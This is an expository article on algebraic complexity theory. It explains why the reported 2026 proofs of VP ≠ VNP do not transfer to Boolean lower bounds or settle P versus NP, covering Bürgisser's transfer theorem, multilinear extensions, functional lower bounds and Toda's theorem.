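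The Riemann hypothesis guarantees a small enough prime. A system that has a complex solution also has one that can be expressed through a root of a single irreducible polynomial h with integer coefficients. Apart from finitely many exceptions, any prime modulo which h has a root will do. If h has degree D, at least about one prime in D has this property in the long run. But D can be exponentially large, and a long-run average does not limit how far one has to search for the first such prime. Under the hypothesis, Koiran and Perifel find one below a as soon as

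π(a) / d^O(n) > √a · log(wa).

Here π(a) is the number of primes up to a, d bounds the degree of the equations, w bounds the sum of the absolute values of their coefficients, and O(n) is at most a constant times n. The left side grows almost in proportion to a, and the right side only slightly faster than √a. The inequality therefore holds for some a with polynomially many bits. There are more suitable primes for larger a, so one can choose p above n! and determine the permanent.

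### Which Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026, three days before the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with Anthropic's models. The proof comes with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

The name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" has more than one meaning. WordDisk's *Extended Riemann hypothesis* uses "generalized" for the hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which govern how primes are spread among remainders, such as the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. It uses "extended" for the hypothesis about Dedekind zeta functions. Each Dedekind zeta function belongs to a number field, which is built by adding a root of a polynomial such as h to the rational numbers. Koiran's method needs the Dedekind version, and *Dedekind Zeta Zeroes and Faster Complex Dimension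 Computation* (2018) looks for weaker assumptions that would give the same saving in a related problem. Complexity theorists usually write "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for the version they need.

Aaronson's announcement does not specify which version of the generalized Riemann hypothesis it refers to. A proof for Dirichlet L-functions alone would not complete Bürgisser's argument, because a circuit's constants can lead to fields whose Dedekind zeta functions are not products of Dirichlet L-functions. Adding the cube root of 2 to the rational numbers gives such a field. The Dirichlet version does cover the field obtained by adding √2, whose Dedekind zeta function is a product of the Riemann zeta function and a Dirichlet L-function.

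Bürgisser's theorem has the premise VP = VNP, which the November proofs show is false over every field. An implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so the theorem no longer needs any Riemann hypothesis in characteristic zero. But because the premise is false, nobody can use the theorem to derive a collapse of Boolean classes.

The transfer is still informative for circuits of superpolynomial size. Its proof turns an algebraic circuit of size s for the n × n permanent into a Boolean circuit whose size is polynomial in s and n. The permanent may still have algebraic circuits of quasipolynomial size, which would give Boolean circuits of quasipolynomial size for every problem in #P. If the algebraic circuits use arbitrary complex constants, this argument relies on the Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions.

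### Circuits without arbitrary constants

The hypothesis is needed only because of the arbitrary constants in circuits, so a model without them avoids it. Guillaume Malod introduced the classes VP⁰ and VNP⁰ for this purpose. A constant-free circuit starts with only 1 and −1 and has to build every other number. VP⁰ also limits the formal degree, which counts each constant as degree 1, like a variable. A sum has the larger of its two terms' formal degrees, and a product has the sum of its factors' formal degrees. Starting from 2 and squaring k times therefore gives formal degree 2ᵏ, so a circuit in VP⁰ cannot produce enormous numbers this way. VNP⁰ is defined from VP⁰ as VNP is from VP.

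*On defining integers in the counting hierarchy and proving lower bounds* (Bürgisser, 2006; journal version 2009) proves a transfer theorem for this model in a few lines. If the permanent has constant-free circuits of polynomial size, then the class PP is contained in P/poly. PP contains yes-or-no problems about whether more than half of all candidate proofs are valid. The proof runs the circuit modulo a prime larger than n! to obtain the permanent of a 0/1 matrix, and computing that permanent is #P-complete. The permanent belongs to VNP⁰, so if PP is not contained in P/poly, then VP⁰ ≠ VNP⁰.

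This separation is now a theorem too. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* that it follows from VP ≠ VNP over any single field. In characteristic zero, if VP⁰ equalled VNP⁰, the permanent would have polynomial-size circuits with no constants except 1 and −1. These are also algebraic circuits over the rational numbers, so the permanent would be in VP, which the November bounds rule out. Bürgisser (2026) notes in *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* that the converse is unclear. A polynomial might have small circuits only if they can use constants that take many operations to build from 1.

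The November theorem also implies that the permanent is not complete for VNP⁰. Bürgisser did not expect anyone to prove it complete, because that would imply VP = VNP over the two-element field, where the permanent equals the determinant. The theorem shows that VP and VNP differ over that field too.

### Why a confirmed consequence does not prove P ≠ NP

By the contrapositive of Bürgisser's theorem, if some NP problem lies outside P/poly, then VP ≠ VNP, assuming the Riemann hypothesis in characteristic zero. P ≠ NP alone is not known to be enough, since NP problems might have small circuits that no fast algorithm can construct. Most theorists believe the stronger, nonuniform statement that NP is not contained in P/poly, so they expected VP ≠ VNP. *An overview of mathematical issues arising in the Geometric complexity theory approach* (2009) lists the collapse that would follow from VP = VNP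 as "great empirical evidence" for Valiant's conjecture.

The 2026 theorem confirms the expectation that VP ≠ VNP, but it does not prove the belief behind it, that NP lies outside P/poly. Every multiple of 4 is even, but an even number such as 6 need not be a multiple of 4. Similarly, VP ≠ VNP can be true whether or not NP lies outside P/poly. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), Anthropic's paper states that it does not settle P versus NP.

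Other Boolean assumptions also imply VP ≠ VNP. If VP equalled VNP, all of P/poly would lie in NC², so it is enough to assume that some problem with polynomial-size circuits has none of depth (log n)². That assumption could hold even if P = NP. Someone who believed that P = NP, but that some polynomial-time computations cannot be made highly parallel, would also have predicted VP ≠ VNP.

Confirming a consequence of a conjecture can still be evidence for the conjecture. If A implies B, learning B raises the probability of A to its earlier value divided by the earlier probability of B. Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% after the November proofs. If we ignore the gap between P ≠ NP and its nonuniform form, this fits an earlier confidence of about 99% in VP ≠ VNP. The increase is small because VP ≠ VNP was already widely expected.

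### A conjecture in the other direction

Bürgisser has conjectured that hard polynomials have consequences for computation with complex numbers. In the 1989 model of Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale, a machine adds, multiplies and divides complex numbers exactly, taking one step per operation, and can test whether a number is zero. The central problem, Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations has a common complex solution. It is complete for this model's version of NP.

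In his 2026 paper, Bürgisser proved that if the Nullstellensatz problem has no polynomial-size circuits with zero tests and without arbitrary constants, then VP⁰ ≠ VNP⁰. He conjectured a converse for circuits with arbitrary constants, which states that if polynomial-size circuits cannot even approximate all of VNP over the complex numbers, then the Nullstellensatz problem has no polynomial-size circuits with zero tests. OpenAI's border bound proves the premise, so only the implication remains to be proved.

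One step towards it concerns the resultant of n quadratic forms in n variables, a polynomial in their coefficients that vanishes exactly when the forms have a common nonzero solution. Bürgisser cites a 2026 result that polynomial-size circuits for the resultant would imply VP = VNP over the complex numbers, so the November theorem rules out such circuits. Extending the result to all nonzero multiples of the resultant would prove the conjecture.

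Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle P versus NP. If some NP problem has no randomized polynomial-time algorithm, then the versions of P and NP for complex numbers differ. Their separation therefore also follows from what theorists believe about Boolean computation, but nobody has shown that it implies P ≠ NP.

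## Why a hard polynomial need not give a hard Boolean function

The obvious way to derive a Boolean lower bound from VP ≠ VNP is by contradiction, but it fails when Boolean circuits have to be converted into algebraic ones. The argument assumes that small Boolean circuits solve some counting problem, converts them into small algebraic circuits for a polynomial such as the permanent, and applies the November theorem. The conversion fails because a Boolean circuit only has to give the right answer on each string of bits, by any means, while an algebraic circuit has to produce one particular polynomial with every coefficient right.

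### Polynomials that agree on bits

Over the two-element field, x² + x is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, since 1 + 1 = 0. It is still not the zero polynomial, because x² and x both have coefficient 1. It takes a nonzero value in the four-element field, which contains an element a with a² = a + 1, so a² + a = 1.

On bits, x² and x are always equal, so replacing every higher power of a variable with the variable itself changes no values. Doing this throughout leaves a polynomial of degree at most one in each variable. Every function on bits has exactly one such polynomial, its multilinear extension. For a function f of two bits it is

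f(0,0)(1 − x)(1 − y) + f(0,1)(1 − x)y + f(1,0)x(1 − y) + f(1,1)xy.

On bits, OR equals the polynomial x + y − xy, and exclusive OR equals x + y − 2xy. For n bits, the corresponding formula has 2ⁿ terms of the same kind. Infinitely many other polynomials take the same values on bits, because x² − x is zero there and adding any multiple of it changes nothing.

The multilinear extension is the natural polynomial to compute when converting a Boolean circuit into an algebraic one, because the permanent is multilinear. If every function with small Boolean circuits had a multilinear extension with small algebraic circuits, algebraic lower bounds would imply Boolean ones. Hrubeš (2015) proved in *On hardness of multilinearization, and VNP-completeness in characteristics two* that if VP ≠ VNP, some function with small Boolean circuits has a multilinear extension without small algebraic circuits.

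### An easy function with a hard extension

Over any field whose characteristic is not 2, the following example shows why a hard polynomial need not give a hard Boolean function. Let the function B take two n × n matrices of bits, e and y. B is 1 if e is a permutation matrix, with exactly one 1 in each row and each column, and y has a 1 wherever e does; otherwise B is 0. A Boolean circuit can compute B with about 3n³ gates by checking that every row of e contains a 1, that no two 1s in e share a row or column, and that y has a 1 wherever e does.

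Let F be the multilinear extension of B. It has one term for each permutation. The term is the product of

- the n entries of y at the positions that the permutation selects,
- the n entries of e at the same positions,
- 1 − eᵢⱼ for each of the other n² − n positions.

When every variable is 0 or 1, the factors from e in each term multiply to 1 if e is the matrix of the term's permutation and to 0 otherwise, so F agrees with B. If every variable of e is instead set to ½, each of the n² factors from e becomes ½ in every term, so F becomes the permanent of y divided by 2^(n²).

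For n = 2, let e have rows (p, q) and (r, s), and let y have rows (a, b) and (c, d). Then

F = ps(1 − q)(1 − r)·ad + qr(1 − p)(1 − s)·bc.

With p = q = r = s = ½, this is ad/16 + bc/16, and multiplying by 2⁴ gives ad + bc, the permanent of y.

One extra multiplication therefore turns a circuit for F into a circuit for the permanent. By Anthropic's bound, F needs at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) gates, so F is not in VP, even though B has Boolean circuits of size about 3n³.

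The value ½ works because a polynomial f of degree one in a single variable satisfies f(0) + f(1) = 2f(½). Applying this to each variable in turn replaces the exponential sum in the definition of VNP with one substitution. Orzel and colleagues point out that, similarly, summing over a variable that occurs only once in a matrix requires no extra computation, for the determinant as well as the permanent. Mahajan, Saurabh and Tavenas, in *VNP=VP in the multilinear world*, proved over every field that such exponential sums increase circuit size by only a polynomial factor for multilinear circuits, in which every gate computes a multilinear polynomial. The hard step in the example is therefore making the polynomial multilinear, since summing over bits afterward takes little extra computation.

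Hrubeš also proved a converse. The multilinear extension of any function in P/poly belongs to VNP, so if VP equalled VNP, all these extensions would have small algebraic circuits. A general conversion from small Boolean circuits to small algebraic circuits for these extensions therefore exists exactly when VP = VNP. The 2026 theorem rules out the conversion needed to apply it to Boolean circuits in general.

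A conversion that works only for particular functions may still exist. For example, small Boolean circuits for the permanent of 0/1 matrices might imply small algebraic circuits for the permanent. Given VP ≠ VNP, a proof of this implication would show that no such Boolean circuits exist. But the proof would have to use some property of the permanent that B does not share, and nobody has found one that is enough.

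### How simple the function can be

Hrubeš showed that the function can be even simpler than B, namely an AND of clauses of the form "xᵢ OR xⱼ" with no negations. Finding a satisfying input is trivial, because setting every variable to 1 works. The function has a circuit with at most about n² gates, yet its multilinear extension is as hard as anything in VNP.

The result also holds in characteristic 2, where ½ does not exist and the permanent is easy. Hrubeš used another polynomial that is complete for VNP over every field, and a different substitution. In one variable, the multilinear extension is f(0)(1 − x) + f(1)x. Replacing x with x/(1 + x) and multiplying by 1 + x gives f(0) + f(1)x, which equals f(0) + f(1) at x = 1. In characteristic 2, the division must be removed before setting x = 1, because 1 + 1 = 0. Strassen's method removes it with at most a polynomial increase in circuit size.

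Another example is the function that is 1 when a string of bits solves every equation in a given linear system over the two-element field. If each equation involves at most two variables, the function's multilinear extension has circuits of size proportional to n. With three variables per equation, the extension can be as hard as VNP, but Gaussian elimination still counts the system's solutions in polynomial time. A hard multilinear extension is therefore no evidence that the function is hard to compute on bits, or even that its solutions are hard to count.

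Algebraic circuits can also compute B cheaply if they only have to be right on bits. Let G be the product of

- 1 − (1 − eᵢ₁)…(1 − eᵢₙ) for each row i,
- 1 − uv for each pair of entries u and v of e in the same row or column,
- 1 − eᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼyᵢⱼ for each position.

This polynomial has degree 2n³ + n² and circuits of size about n³, up to a constant factor, so it is in VP. It equals F at every 0/1 input. The two differ elsewhere. For n = 2 with every variable of e set to ½, 16F is ad + bc, while 16G is

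(729/4096)(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c)(1 + d).

The November theorem excludes small circuits for F and has no bearing on G. A Boolean circuit for B corresponds to something like G.

### Terms that have to cancel

Translating a Boolean circuit gate by gate produces an algebraic circuit of about the same size that gives the same outputs on 0/1 inputs. But the polynomial it computes may have exponential degree, and VP allows only polynomial degree.

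Lifting that limit would not help for the permanent. Strassen showed that a circuit of size s can be converted into circuits of total size of order sk² that compute the homogeneous parts of its polynomial up to degree k. The permanent of an n × n matrix has degree n, so if a circuit for it computes intermediate results of higher degree, all the terms of degree above n must cancel before the output. Dropping those terms from the start increases the circuit's size by a factor of only about n².

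When the inputs are bits, high-degree terms turn into terms of lower degree, so they do not have to cancel. Zhou gives the example of x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂, which agree on all bits. Keeping only the part of x₁²x₂ of degree at most 2 leaves 0, which is a different function. Discarding high-degree terms, which works for polynomials, therefore fails for Boolean functions. A Boolean circuit might gain a great deal from high-degree intermediate results, and algebraic lower bounds do not limit that gain.

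Hrubeš has an example of how much the rule x² = x can change. The product

(x₁₁z₁ + … + x₁ₙzₙ)(x₂₁z₁ + … + x₂ₙzₙ)…(xₙ₁z₁ + … + xₙₙzₙ)

takes about 2n² gates. For n = 2 it expands to

x₁₁x₂₁z₁² + x₁₂x₂₂z₂² + (x₁₁x₂₂ + x₁₂x₂₁)z₁z₂.

Replacing z₁² with z₁ and z₂² with z₂ lowers the degree of the first two terms to 3. The part of degree 4 is then z₁z₂ times the permanent. In general, the part of degree 2n is z₁z₂…zₙ times the n × n permanent, and Strassen's method extracts it. So a polynomial with a very small circuit has the same value on every 0/1 input as one with no polynomial-size circuit.

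### Bit operations and constants

Valiant's model treats arithmetic operations as single steps, as *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* describes. If a variable stands for a whole number, the circuit has no access to its binary digits. Even a simple comparison can then require a polynomial of very high degree. Suppose a polynomial p over the rational numbers tests whether a k-bit number u is the largest possible, so that p(u) is 1 for u = 2ᵏ − 1 and 0 for every smaller u. It has at least 2ᵏ − 1 roots, so its degree is at least 2ᵏ − 1, which is more than a billion for k = 30. A Boolean circuit for the same 30-bit test needs only 29 AND gates, because the largest 30-bit number has all digits equal to 1.

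This difference disappears when each digit is a separate variable, because the product of the 30 digits is the same test. The difference matters for matrices with large entries, but not for 0/1 matrices.

Computers can also use bits as an address in a table. The Four Russians method, which Arlazarov, Dinic, Kronrod and Faradzhev published in 1970, speeds up the multiplication of two n × n matrices of bits this way. Over the two-element field, each row of the product is the sum of the rows of the right-hand matrix selected by the bits in the corresponding row of the left-hand matrix. The method splits the rows of the right-hand matrix into blocks of about log n and lists all n or so possible sums within each block. A group of about log n bits from the left-hand matrix is then the address of the sum for that block. For n = 1024, one look-up replaces up to ten row additions. Building the tables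 takes about as many additions as using them, so the total falls from up to about a million row additions to about 210,000.

Table look-up saves only a factor of log n, which cannot turn superpolynomial work into polynomial work, and algorithms based on fast matrix multiplication are faster for large n. The saving also depends on a machine that can fetch a table entry in one step. A Boolean circuit has to build each look-up from gates, and the number of gates grows with the size of the table. Table look-up therefore shows what access to bits allows, but it does not explain why the algebraic bound fails to transfer.

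Arbitrary constants, by contrast, give algebraic circuits an advantage. A circuit over the real numbers may contain a constant whose digits list the answers for all 2ⁿ inputs, although it has no general way to extract those digits using few operations. The November bounds hold even for circuits with such constants, so in this respect they are stronger than a Boolean application would need. Removing the constants does not reverse the known implication, because the constant-free version that Chukhin and colleagues use still goes from easy polynomials to easy Boolean problems.

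### Satisfiability and zero testing

Fortnow illustrates how different the two models may be with a contrast on Computational Complexity. Take a Boolean circuit of depth 2, an AND of several ORs of variables and negated variables, such as

(x OR y) AND (NOT x OR z).

Deciding whether some input makes a Boolean circuit output 1 is NP-complete. The corresponding question for an arithmetic circuit in VP is whether it computes a nonzero polynomial, which a randomized algorithm can answer in polynomial time.

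The algorithm evaluates the circuit at random numbers. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if a nonzero polynomial has degree d and each variable takes a random value from a set of N field elements, the result is 0 with probability at most d/N. With N = 100d, a single trial misses a nonzero polynomial at most 1% of the time. If the values are only 0 and 1, then N = 2, and the bound is useless for d ≥ 2 because d/N is at least 1. For example, the product x₁x₂…x₃₀ is nonzero at only one of about a billion 0/1 inputs.

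The contrast comes as much from testing whether a polynomial is identically zero, rather than zero on every 0/1 input, as from the gates. Replacing the gates of "x AND NOT x" with arithmetic gates gives x(1 − x), which is a nonzero polynomial although no bit satisfies the formula. Similarly, each clause of a depth-2 formula becomes a nonzero polynomial, so the product of these polynomials is also nonzero. The random test therefore gives the same result whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether an algebraic circuit is zero on every 0/1 input is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable.

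A circuit for the multilinear extension would remove this obstacle, because the extension is the zero polynomial exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Over the rational numbers, setting all n variables to ½ and multiplying the result by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments. A polynomial-time algorithm that turned formulas into circuits for their multilinear extensions would therefore put NP in randomized polynomial time. This was already a strong reason to doubt that an efficient conversion exists. The November theorem shows that some extensions have no small circuits at all.

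Fortnow concludes only that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. The examples show that an easy function can have a hard multilinear extension. They do not show that small Boolean circuits can compute the permanent of 0/1 matrices, and most theorists believe that they cannot.

### Lower bounds for every polynomial that agrees

A lower bound would carry over to Boolean circuits if it held for every polynomial with the right values on 0/1 inputs, instead of only one. *Functional lower bounds for arithmetic circuits and connections to boolean circuit complexity* (Forbes, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2016) studies such bounds, called functional lower bounds. A functional lower bound for a polynomial applies to every circuit that functionally computes it, meaning that the circuit agrees with the polynomial at every 0/1 input.

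For general circuits over the two-element field, with no limit on degree, proving a functional lower bound is the same as proving a Boolean circuit lower bound. Multiplication is AND, addition is exclusive OR, and with the constant 1 these gates can build any Boolean circuit. A superpolynomial functional bound for an NP problem against such circuits would therefore prove P ≠ NP. Functional bounds against weaker circuits also have Boolean consequences, which makes them useful intermediate steps.

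Forbes and colleagues proved such a consequence for ACC⁰. This class contains the problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size Boolean circuits can solve using NOT gates, AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, and gates that count their inputs modulo a fixed number. The proof starts from a theorem of Yao and of Beigel and Tarui, which turns every ACC⁰ circuit into one with two layers. The lower layer has t OR gates, each with polylogarithmically many inputs, where t is quasipolynomial in n. The circuit's output depends only on how many of these gates output 1.

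On bits, each OR gate equals a polynomial gᵢ in few variables, so the number of gates that output 1 is g₁ + … + gₜ. Over the rational numbers, or a large enough finite field, some polynomial p in one variable of degree at most t maps each possible count to the circuit's output. The circuit therefore agrees on bits with p(g₁ + … + gₜ), which is a combination of at most t + 1 powers of one low-degree polynomial. For the exclusive OR of x and y, the count is x + y, and p must take the values 0, 1 and 0 at the counts 0, 1 and 2. The polynomial p(c) = 2c − c² does this, so 2(x + y) − (x + y)² equals the exclusive OR on all bits.

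If ACC⁰ circuits could compute the binary digits of the permanent of a 0/1 matrix, adding these expressions, weighted by the right powers of two, would give a quasipolynomial-size sum of powers of low-degree polynomials that equals the permanent on all 0/1 inputs. A functional lower bound above every quasipolynomial for such sums would therefore show that ACC⁰ does not contain #P. That would be a major Boolean result. In 2011 Ryan Williams proved that some problem in NEXP, which is like NP but allows exponential time, has no ACC⁰ circuits. Separating #P from ACC⁰ would still be much weaker than proving P ≠ NP, because ACC⁰ circuits are very restricted.

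For formal polynomials, an exponential lower bound for sums of powers of low-degree polynomials was already known when Forbes and colleagues wrote. The same bound is missing for the functional problem, where it must hold for every polynomial that agrees with the hard one on bits. For example, Nisan and Wigderson had proved an exponential lower bound for the sum of all products of d different variables among x₁, …, xₙ, in a model that allows only sums of products of d linear expressions. But on bits, this polynomial depends only on the number of ones, h = x₁ + … + xₙ. It equals h(h − 1)/2 for d = 2 and h(h − 1)…(h − d + 1)/d! in general. A single product of d linear expressions therefore computes it on bits, at least when the field allows division by d!.

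The usual methods fail because they measure a polynomial by its partial derivatives, and two polynomials that agree on bits can have very different derivatives. For example, (x + y)² equals x + y + 2xy when x and y are bits. Up to constant factors, (x + y)² and its derivatives are (x + y)², x + y and 1, which span a space of dimension 3. For x + y + 2xy, they are x + y + 2xy, 1 + 2x, 1 + 2y and 1, which span a space of dimension 4. In n variables, the dimension is about n for (x₁ + … + xₙ)ⁿ and at least 2ⁿ for the multilinear polynomial that agrees with it on bits.

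Forbes and colleagues used a polynomial's values instead of its derivatives. They split the variables into two groups, set those in the first group to 0 or 1 in many ways, and counted the linearly independent functions of the second group that resulted. This count depends only on the polynomial's values at 0/1 inputs, so it is the same for all polynomials that agree on those inputs.

The hard polynomial has variables xᵢⱼ in d rows of m, where m is a prime power. It has one term x₁,ₚ₍₁₎x₂,ₚ₍₂₎…x_d,ₚ₍d₎ for each polynomial p of low degree over the field with m elements. If d is even and p has degree below d/2, the choices in the first d/2 rows determine p, as do the choices in the last d/2. Each of the m^(d/2) ways to choose variables from the first half is therefore paired with a different monomial from the second half, and these monomials are linearly independent. A product of d linear expressions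 contributes at most 2ᵈ independent functions, because it expands into 2ᵈ pieces, each a function of the first-half variables times a function of the second-half variables. Writing the hard polynomial as a sum of such products therefore takes at least m^(d/2)/2ᵈ of them. For d = 20 and m = 401, the polynomial has 8,020 variables and needs at least about 10²⁰ products.

They also proved an exponential functional bound for certain circuits of depth 4, but only if the degree in each variable stays below a constant. The expressions that come from ACC⁰ violate this condition because they contain powers as high as t. The separation of #P from ACC⁰ would require removing the condition for circuits whose lowest product gates have few inputs.

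Functional bounds are also used to study algebraic proofs. For example, over the rational numbers, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n + 1) is never 0 when every variable is 0 or 1. A standard algebraic proof of this contains a polynomial that agrees on bits with 1/(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n + 1)). If every such polynomial needs large circuits, the proof must be long. *Separation Results for Constant-Depth and Multilinear Ideal Proof Systems* (Behera, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to show that several restricted proof systems differ in power.

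### What the 2026 proofs give for functions

The November proofs do not supply the functional bounds that a Boolean result needs. They bound the circuit size of a formal polynomial by decomposing a small circuit into low-rank terms that are multilinear in the blocks of variables. Zhou points out that this decomposition does not carry over to functions. The rule x² = x mixes parts of different degrees, so a circuit that is correct on bits need not contain the multilinear part used in the argument.

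VP ≠ VNP does imply a functional bound for multilinear circuits, almost automatically. Two multilinear polynomials that agree on all 0/1 inputs are equal, so a multilinear circuit that gives the permanent of every 0/1 matrix must compute the permanent polynomial itself, and no polynomial-size circuit does. The bound therefore excludes only that one polynomial.

The theorem rules out more algebraic circuits if they must also be correct on larger inputs. Over the rational numbers, a polynomial of degree at most D in each variable is determined by its values at the points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to D. Suppose a family of algebraic circuits has polynomial size and degree at most D, where D is polynomial in n. If these circuits gave the right permanent for every matrix with whole-number entries from 0 to D, they would compute the permanent as a formal polynomial, which the November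 theorem rules out. Each entry has only about log D binary digits, but a Boolean circuit can work on the digits separately, so this does not give a Boolean lower bound either.

For Boolean circuits, Zhou works instead with the array that lists a function's value at every input. This array depends only on the function, so the ambiguity between polynomials does not arise. The resulting lower bounds for general Boolean circuits are only slightly more than linear in the input length. Zhou poses the open problem of finding a version of the geometric argument that respects x² = x and gives superpolynomial bounds for a problem in NP. Even a bound of N^(1+ε) for some fixed ε > 0, where N is the input length in bits, would be progress.

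## The Boolean statement that matches VP ≠ VNP, and its distance from P ≠ NP

On Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP as the claim that polynomial-size Boolean circuits of depth O((log n)²) cannot compute all #P functions, which means that #P does not lie in nonuniform NC². This fits the definitions better than P ≠ NP does, because VNP corresponds to #P rather than NP, and VP to a nonuniform class rather than P. P/poly is too large a match for VP, because every family in VP has polynomial-size circuits of depth only O((log n)²). The Boolean counterpart is weaker than the claim that NP lies outside P/poly, but Fortnow would still count it as a major separation. It is open, and it does not follow from the November theorem, because a Boolean circuit only has to be correct on 0/1 inputs.

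### Cutting a circuit in half

Valiant, Sven Skyum, Stuart Berkowitz and Charles Rackoff found the conversion to shallow circuits in 1983. Laurent Hyafil had reached a similar depth in 1979, but his circuits could grow to quasipolynomial size (Mahajan 2013, *Algebraic Complexity Classes*).

The idea is easiest to see in a circuit that starts with two variables u₀ and v₀ and updates them n times by the rule

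uₖ = aₖuₖ₋₁ + bₖvₖ₋₁

vₖ = cₖuₖ₋₁ + dₖvₖ₋₁,

with new variables aₖ, bₖ, cₖ and dₖ at each step. Every step needs the result of the one before, so the depth is about 2n. Multiplying everything out would give uₙ 2ⁿ terms. But uₙ depends on the first half of the steps only through the two values at the midpoint m = n/2:

uₙ = P·uₘ + Q·vₘ.

P and Q contain only variables from the second half, so a circuit can compute P, Q, uₘ and vₘ in parallel and combine them with three gates. Each of the four has about half the degree of uₙ and can be cut the same way. For n = 1,024, about ten rounds of cutting replace 1,024 consecutive steps.

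A general circuit has no midpoint, so the proof cuts it by degree. The version in *Polynomial-Time PIT from (Almost) Necessary Assumptions* (2025) begins by splitting each gate into copies, one for each degree up to the degree d of the output f. Every gate then computes a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree. Next it selects the multiplication gates w that have degree at least d/2 although both their inputs, w₁ and w₂, have degree below d/2. Suppose we walk down from the output, taking either input at an addition gate and the input of higher degree at a multiplication gate. For d > 2, every such walk passes through exactly one selected gate, and so

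f = Σ [f : w] · w₁ · w₂, summed over the selected gates w.

The factor [f : w], called a gate quotient, collects everything that multiplies w on the way to the output, as P and Q do in the example. Its degree, d minus the degree of w, is at most d/2, so all three factors have at most half the degree of f. A similar formula with five factors splits the gate quotients.

After about log d rounds, only linear polynomials remain. Each round multiplies a few factors and adds polynomially many products, which takes depth O(log n) if the additions form a balanced tree, so the total depth is O((log n)²). The size stays polynomial because the construction uses only one polynomial for each gate and each pair of gates.

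*Arithmetic circuits* (2010) gives another proof, which sorts the gates into slices by degree (1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7, and so on). The product of two gates in one slice falls in a higher slice, so each gate is a linear combination of other gates in its slice, with coefficients from lower slices. Repeated matrix squaring then computes all the gates in a slice in about log n steps. This gives depth O((log n)²) if addition gates may have any number of inputs, but O((log n)³) if they are limited to two.

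Converting the algebraic circuit to a Boolean one can also raise the exponent of log n in the depth. Over the two-element field, each gate becomes a single Boolean gate and the depth does not change. In characteristic zero, the wires carry remainders with polynomially many bits, and each operation on them takes Boolean depth O(log n). Multiplying this by the algebraic circuit's depth gives (log n)³, the bound that Mahajan attributes to Bürgisser. *Approximating the Determinant of Well-Conditioned Matrices by Shallow Circuits* (2019) gives a form of the 1983 theorem that has only O(log d) layers when additions may have any number of inputs. A Boolean circuit can add polynomially many numbers of this length in depth O(log n), so using this form brings the total back to O((log n)²).

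### Which statement implies which

The counterpart is one of five Boolean statements that are easy to confuse. They are connected to one another and to Valiant's conjecture as follows:

- If NP does not lie in P/poly, then P ≠ NP, because P/poly contains P.
- If NP does not lie in P/poly, then neither does #P, because a circuit that outputs the number of solutions also shows whether there are any.
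- If P ≠ NP, then polynomial-time algorithms cannot compute all #P functions, again because a count settles whether a solution exists.
- If #P does not lie in P/poly, then polynomial-time algorithms cannot compute all #P functions, because small circuits can simulate fast algorithms.
- If #P does not lie in P/poly, then it does not lie in NC², because NC² is part of P/poly.
- If #P does not lie in NC², then VP ≠ VNP, by Bürgisser's transfer theorem (with its Riemann hypothesis in characteristic zero).

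Only VP ≠ VNP has a proof. All five Boolean statements are open, and nobody has proved the reverse of any of these implications. The table shows why, using three scenarios that no known theorem, including VP ≠ VNP, rules out.

| Statement | P = NP, but counting needs large circuits | P ≠ NP, but NC² circuits can count | Counting takes polynomial time, but part of P lies outside NC² |
|---|---|---|---|
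| NP is not in P/poly | false | false | false |
| P ≠ NP | false | true | false |
| #P is not in P/poly | true | false | false |
| #P is not in NC² | true | false | true |
| #P functions are not all computable in polynomial time | true | true | false |

The strongest statement is that NP lies outside P/poly, since it implies the other four. Neither P ≠ NP nor Fortnow's counterpart is known to imply the other. Of the two, only the counterpart holds in the first scenario, and only P ≠ NP holds in the second. The same two scenarios separate P ≠ NP from the claim that #P lies outside P/poly. The second and third scenarios separate the counterpart from the claim that some #P function takes more than polynomial time.

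### Counting and deciding

Assigning workers to jobs shows how much harder counting can be than deciding. To find a complete assignment, an algorithm starts with a partial one and picks a worker who has no job. It looks for a chain in which this worker takes a job from a second worker, who takes one from a third, and so on until someone moves to a free job. Such a chain gives one more worker a job. If there is none, no complete assignment exists. Each search is fast, but counting the complete assignments is #P-complete.

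A superpolynomial lower bound on Boolean circuits for this count would therefore place #P outside P/poly, a far stronger result than the November theorem. It would not settle P versus NP, and the decision problem behind the count is easy.

Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy if it can query a #P counting function once. The proof first applies random filters, like those of Valiant and Vazirani, to each quantifier in turn. This reduces the problem to whether some count a is odd, and the answer is correct for most choices of the random bits.

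One more count then replaces the randomness. The polynomial 3a⁴ + 4a³ turns an even number into a multiple of 4 and an odd number into one less than a multiple of 4. For example, 2 becomes 80, and 3 becomes 351. Each further application squares the modulus, so the same pattern holds for 16, then for 256, and so on. With r random bits, about log r applications make the modulus larger than 2ʳ. The results for all 2ʳ random strings are then added together. Modulo the final modulus, the sum equals minus the number of strings that led to an odd count, so its remainder shows whether most strings led to "odd" or "even". The sum is a #P function because adding and multiplying counts gives counts of larger sets of proofs.

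By Toda's theorem, small circuits for #P would give small circuits for the whole polynomial hierarchy. No converse is known. If P = NP, the hierarchy collapses to P, and Larry Stockmeyer's 1983 method would estimate any #P count to within 1% in polynomial time, but exact counting could still be hard. If exact counting belonged to some fixed level of the hierarchy, the hierarchy would collapse to about that level, which most theorists doubt.

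### One algorithm, or a circuit for each length

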